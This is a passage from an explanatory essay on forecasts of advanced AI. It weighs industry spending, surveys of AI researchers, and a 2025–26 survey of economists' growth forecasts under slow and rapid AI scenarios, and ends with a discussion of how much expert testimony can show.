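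The much larger sums that established companies spend are harder to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together made about $448 billion of capital investments in 2025. These included warehouses, offices and data centres for existing customers. A company that thought superintelligence impossible could still justify most of its AI spending if it expected more people to pay for chatbots and coding agents.

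If superintelligent AI can be built, spending on experiments, chips and researchers makes developers more likely to succeed. Spending is therefore better evidence about when a feasible system might arrive than about whether one is feasible.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of these problems, because most respondents do not run AI companies. In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and they released the results in January 2024. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

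The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. The dates are 69 years apart even though occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents may have imagined isolated exercises when they read "task" and a whole person with colleagues and responsibilities when they read "occupation". Whatever the reason, the researchers did not have one stable forecast.

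Their answers were also changing quickly. A similar survey in 2022 had put the date for every task at 2060, so the typical forecast went from 38 years away in 2022 to 24 years away in 2023. That drop is much larger than the one year that had passed, so it doesn't fit O'Sullivan's complaint that predicted dates keep getting pushed back, although the history of AI promises does. Researchers had just seen ChatGPT, and may have learned from it or overreacted to it.

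At least one of the 2023 forecasts was far too late. Respondents expected AI to take until about the middle of the century to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took less than three years. Their expertise in AI did not prevent a large error on a precisely defined question. The 2047 forecast for every task is not necessarily too late as well, because mathematics suits computers unusually well and the date for every task depends on the slowest one.

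In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, reported a survey with 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics. In the survey, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. The question was about present methods, the most demanding of the four senses of feasibility, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within ten years by some new method. People often quote the result as scepticism about AGI in general, which the question did not cover.

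Events have neither confirmed nor refuted the majority's view. Besides building larger models, developers have since relied more on training models with rewards and on running thousands of agents together. People who consider these techniques new can argue that scaling alone was insufficient, but those who see them as extensions of what existed in early 2025 can credit current approaches with the progress. A repeat of the survey would have to list which techniques count as current.

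More recent projects try to make forecasts easier to check. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, asks computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry for new forecasts every month over three years, so anyone can see how their views change as results come in.

### Why rapid progress barely moves growth forecasts

Some of the most detailed forecasts concern the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The survey took eight hours on average, and most of the experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed it.

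Respondents estimated the probability of AI reaching each of three levels of ability by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the "rapid" scenario, AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, writes prize-winning books, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability.

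They then forecast annual US economic growth, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario comes true. The table gives the median forecasts.

| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Skilled forecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

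The economists' forecasts imply that rapid AI progress would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. That is a large gain, but the American economy grew faster than 3.5% a year for two decades after the Second World War. No group's median forecast was close to the 30% annual growth that some economists consider possible with AGI.

One explanation is that respondents foresaw obstacles to growth. In their written reasons, economists most often mentioned slow adoption, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to affect productivity. They also expected shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars to hold back growth. Some thought social unrest or many people leaving work could reduce output even if the AI worked perfectly.

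Cunningham doubts that frictions are enough to explain the moderate forecasts. The AI in the rapid scenario is close to the AGI in his models, which produces enormous growth even with slow adoption, and the scenario describes only 2030, with another two decades of progress to come. People have suggested to him that the forecasts are moderate because AGI might either raise or lower GDP. Cunningham replies that the respondents' pessimistic forecasts should then be lower with rapid progress than without it, but they are generally higher. For 2025–29, for example, the median economist gave growth a 90% chance of exceeding 1.2% a year in the rapid scenario, compared with 1.0% overall.

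The forecasts may also be low because respondents did not take the scenario literally. Karger and colleagues report that those who departed from the description most often imagined faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. They consider this a limited problem because the departures were fairly consistent. That consistency is a good reason to doubt that misreadings explain why economists disagree with one another, but misreadings could still explain why the forecasts are low. If most respondents imagined clumsy robots instead of capable ones, they were forecasting the effects of a weaker machine than the survey described. Karger and colleagues also suggest that the survey's charts of past growth may have tied the forecasts too closely to history.

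Economists who read the question literally can also give low forecasts, because the scenario covers only "most" tasks. An economist who agrees with Jones and Tonetti about bottlenecks would predict modest growth from a machine that does most tasks and explosive growth from one that does all of them. The survey cannot distinguish this economist from one who doesn't believe in explosive growth. A question about a machine that can do every task would distinguish them.

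Karger and colleagues also tried to measure what economists disagree about. Cunningham had argued that they disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues split the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 by source. Disagreement about how much growth a given scenario would bring accounted for about 16%, and disagreement about which scenario is likely accounted for 0.3%. Almost all the rest came from the uncertainty of individual economists, who gave wide ranges even when told how capable AI would be. This is evidence against Cunningham's claim, but it is weaker than it appears. If two economists imagined different machines when they read the same scenario, their disagreement about AI would be counted as a disagreement about economics.

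AI progress so far does not fit any one of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. AI agents now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day, which the slow scenario described for 2030. In mathematics, AI has already condensed years of research into days, as in the rapid scenario, while robots remain far from being able to help in any home. In February 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the main survey's respondents had, but the two groups' economic forecasts were almost the same.

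### What testimony can show

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Fisher and Severini give a reason to be cautious about all such forecasts. They argue that people who expect AGI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree less about the technology than about history: whether intelligence requires biology, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether technological progress continues, speeds up or levels off. Knowing exactly how a language model works gives a researcher no special knowledge of these questions. Hinton has attributed the divide between optimists and pessimists to temperament, describing himself as "mildly depressed".

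Their example of the historian Henry Adams shows how confident such views can be. In the early 1900s, Adams generalised the doubling rate of coal extraction into a law of acceleration and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His error was to apply a trend in coal to human thought, and expertise in mining would not have corrected it.

Fisher and Severini's argument is more convincing about decades than about the next year or two. Someone who works with an unreleased model knows things about its successor that no historian does, and any mistakes they make soon become obvious. That advantage fades over longer periods, and surveying many people does not restore it. The 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey had read many of the same papers and used the same chatbots, so their answers were far from independent.

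Experts who say something cannot be done deserve the same scrutiny as those who say it can. Others can check a proof or a physical law without trusting the expert who cites it, but the 76% in the AAAI survey gave only their judgement.

Developers could make their forecasts more useful by publishing probabilities for precise tasks and dates. OpenAI's forecast of very small discoveries in 2026 was specific enough that it could be proved wrong. Altman's prediction that the world "may see the arrival of robots" by 2027 will be hard to prove wrong whatever happens, because it gives no probability and doesn't specify what the robots must be able to do.
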